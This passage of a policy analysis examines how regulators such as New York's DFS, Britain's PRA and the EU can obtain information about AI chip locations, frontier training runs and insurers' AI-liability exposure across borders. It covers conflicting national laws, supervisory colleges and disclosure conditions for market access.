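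A data centre in Malaysia that identifies a Chinese customer and then cuts it off may keep its access to American chips but face a lawsuit in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lets Chinese companies sue anyone who helps carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. Such a lawsuit matters most if the data centre has assets in China.

Data centres can reduce these conflicts by getting customers' consent to disclosure before signing contracts with them. They could also let a local auditor check the customer list and certify that no restricted company exceeds the threshold. The certificate would reveal less than the list, so BIS would have to decide whether it was enough.

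### Which countries have the chips

These conflicts are less of a problem for a government when the data centre is on its territory. The government can inspect the building, and the provider cannot easily claim that another country's law governs what happens there.

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, maps where six large cloud companies offered AI chips to the public in October 2023. It counts "cloud regions", clusters of connected data centres in one area. Of 187 regions in 39 countries, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia AI chips they tracked. Most of the world's countries had no cloud region.

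| Place | Regions with AI chips | With A100 chips (2020) | With H100 chips (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 27 | 9 | 0 |
| United States | 22 | 18 | 8 |
| European Union | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Singapore | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| World | 101 | 48 | 9 |

Eight of the nine cloud regions with H100s, then the most powerful of these chips, were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. A regulator looking for frontier training in the public cloud would have found few other countries with suitable chips.

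The map is a rough guide. A region with a hundred chips counts the same as one with a hundred thousand, and the map leaves out companies' private clusters and the chips that Google designs for itself. It is also three years old. Companies have since built large AI data centres in places such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates, so more governments now have significant compute in their territory.

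Where a company is based also affects which governments can obtain its records. All six providers in the study are American or Chinese. Under a 2018 US law, the CLOUD Act, an American provider that receives valid legal process under the Stored Communications Act must hand over records it controls, even if it stores them abroad. The US government can therefore obtain some records from Amazon's data centres in Singapore, but Singapore has no equivalent power over Amazon's data centres in Virginia.

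The Stored Communications Act gives foreign regulators one advantage, because its bar on voluntarily giving customer records to government agencies covers only American agencies. A Dutch regulator could therefore ask Microsoft's Dutch business how many chips a customer had rented without triggering that bar, while DFS could not. Dutch and EU law would still apply, and the exception does not cover the contents of customers' files.

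The United States has most of the advanced chips, but New York's position is weaker than this suggests because many of the data centres are in other states. The New York Department of Financial Services (DFS) would need to show that a training run in Texas had some connection to New York, such as the developer's plan to offer the finished model there.

### Asking through other regulators

DFS may not need to question the London affiliate itself. Britain's PRA can demand the same information under British law and pass it on.

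Supervisors of international insurance groups already meet in "supervisory colleges" to discuss a group's risks. If DFS found that a New York insurer had a large exposure to one AI developer, it could ask the college whether other companies in the group did too. The PRA might find $200 million of exposure in London, a German supervisor might find another $150 million, and the college could work out how much the group would lose from one event. DFS could not compile that total alone without risking the problem Florida had.

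The International Association of Insurance Supervisors also has an agreement under which its signatories, including several US states, answer one another's requests for confidential information. A regulator must explain why it needs the information, keep it confidential and generally get permission before passing it on. DFS could not assume that its AI office may read what the PRA sends for insurance supervision, so DFS should ask for that permission in its original request.

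Cooperation can also fail because the other regulator refuses, which is likely if it thinks the request is about AI policy instead of an insurer's finances. Even a willing regulator can share only what it has or can lawfully get. If no supervisor in the college has asked insurers about AI liability, a meeting will not produce the answer. A common form that lists the developer, model, policy limit and reinsurer would help more than a general discussion of AI risk.

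#### Conditions for entering a market

A government can also make disclosure a condition of doing business in its market. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU before they sell there. The representative must keep the model's technical documents and give them to the AI Office on request. This gives the EU someone to question even if the developer and its data centres are in California.

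New York could similarly require insurers to obtain certain information before they reinsure an affiliate's AI policies. The duty would apply to the New York company's own decision to take on risk, so New York would have a much closer link to what it was regulating than Florida had. If the affiliate could not legally provide the information, the New York insurer could decline the business.

When a state makes disclosure a condition of access to its market, the condition has to concern business in the state. California and Florida both imposed disclosure conditions and lost in court. A regulator cannot make a foreign transaction local by threatening a company's local licence.

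Federal agreements have since weakened the link between certification and lower collateral, one of the conditions that DFS relied on in 2013. The United States signed agreements with the EU in 2017 and Britain in 2018 that led states to stop requiring collateral from EU and British reinsurers that meet certain financial standards. States have extended the same treatment to qualifying reinsurers from Switzerland, Bermuda and Japan. These reinsurers must still accept some reporting duties, but DFS has less freedom to add new ones.

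The two agreements also limit what American regulators can demand about a European or British group's worldwide business. They broadly leave supervision of that business to the group's home regulator, but let a host regulator ask for information it considers necessary to prevent serious harm to policyholders or financial stability. General curiosity about an AI model would not meet that test, but a possible $500 million loss from the model might if the insurer is small.
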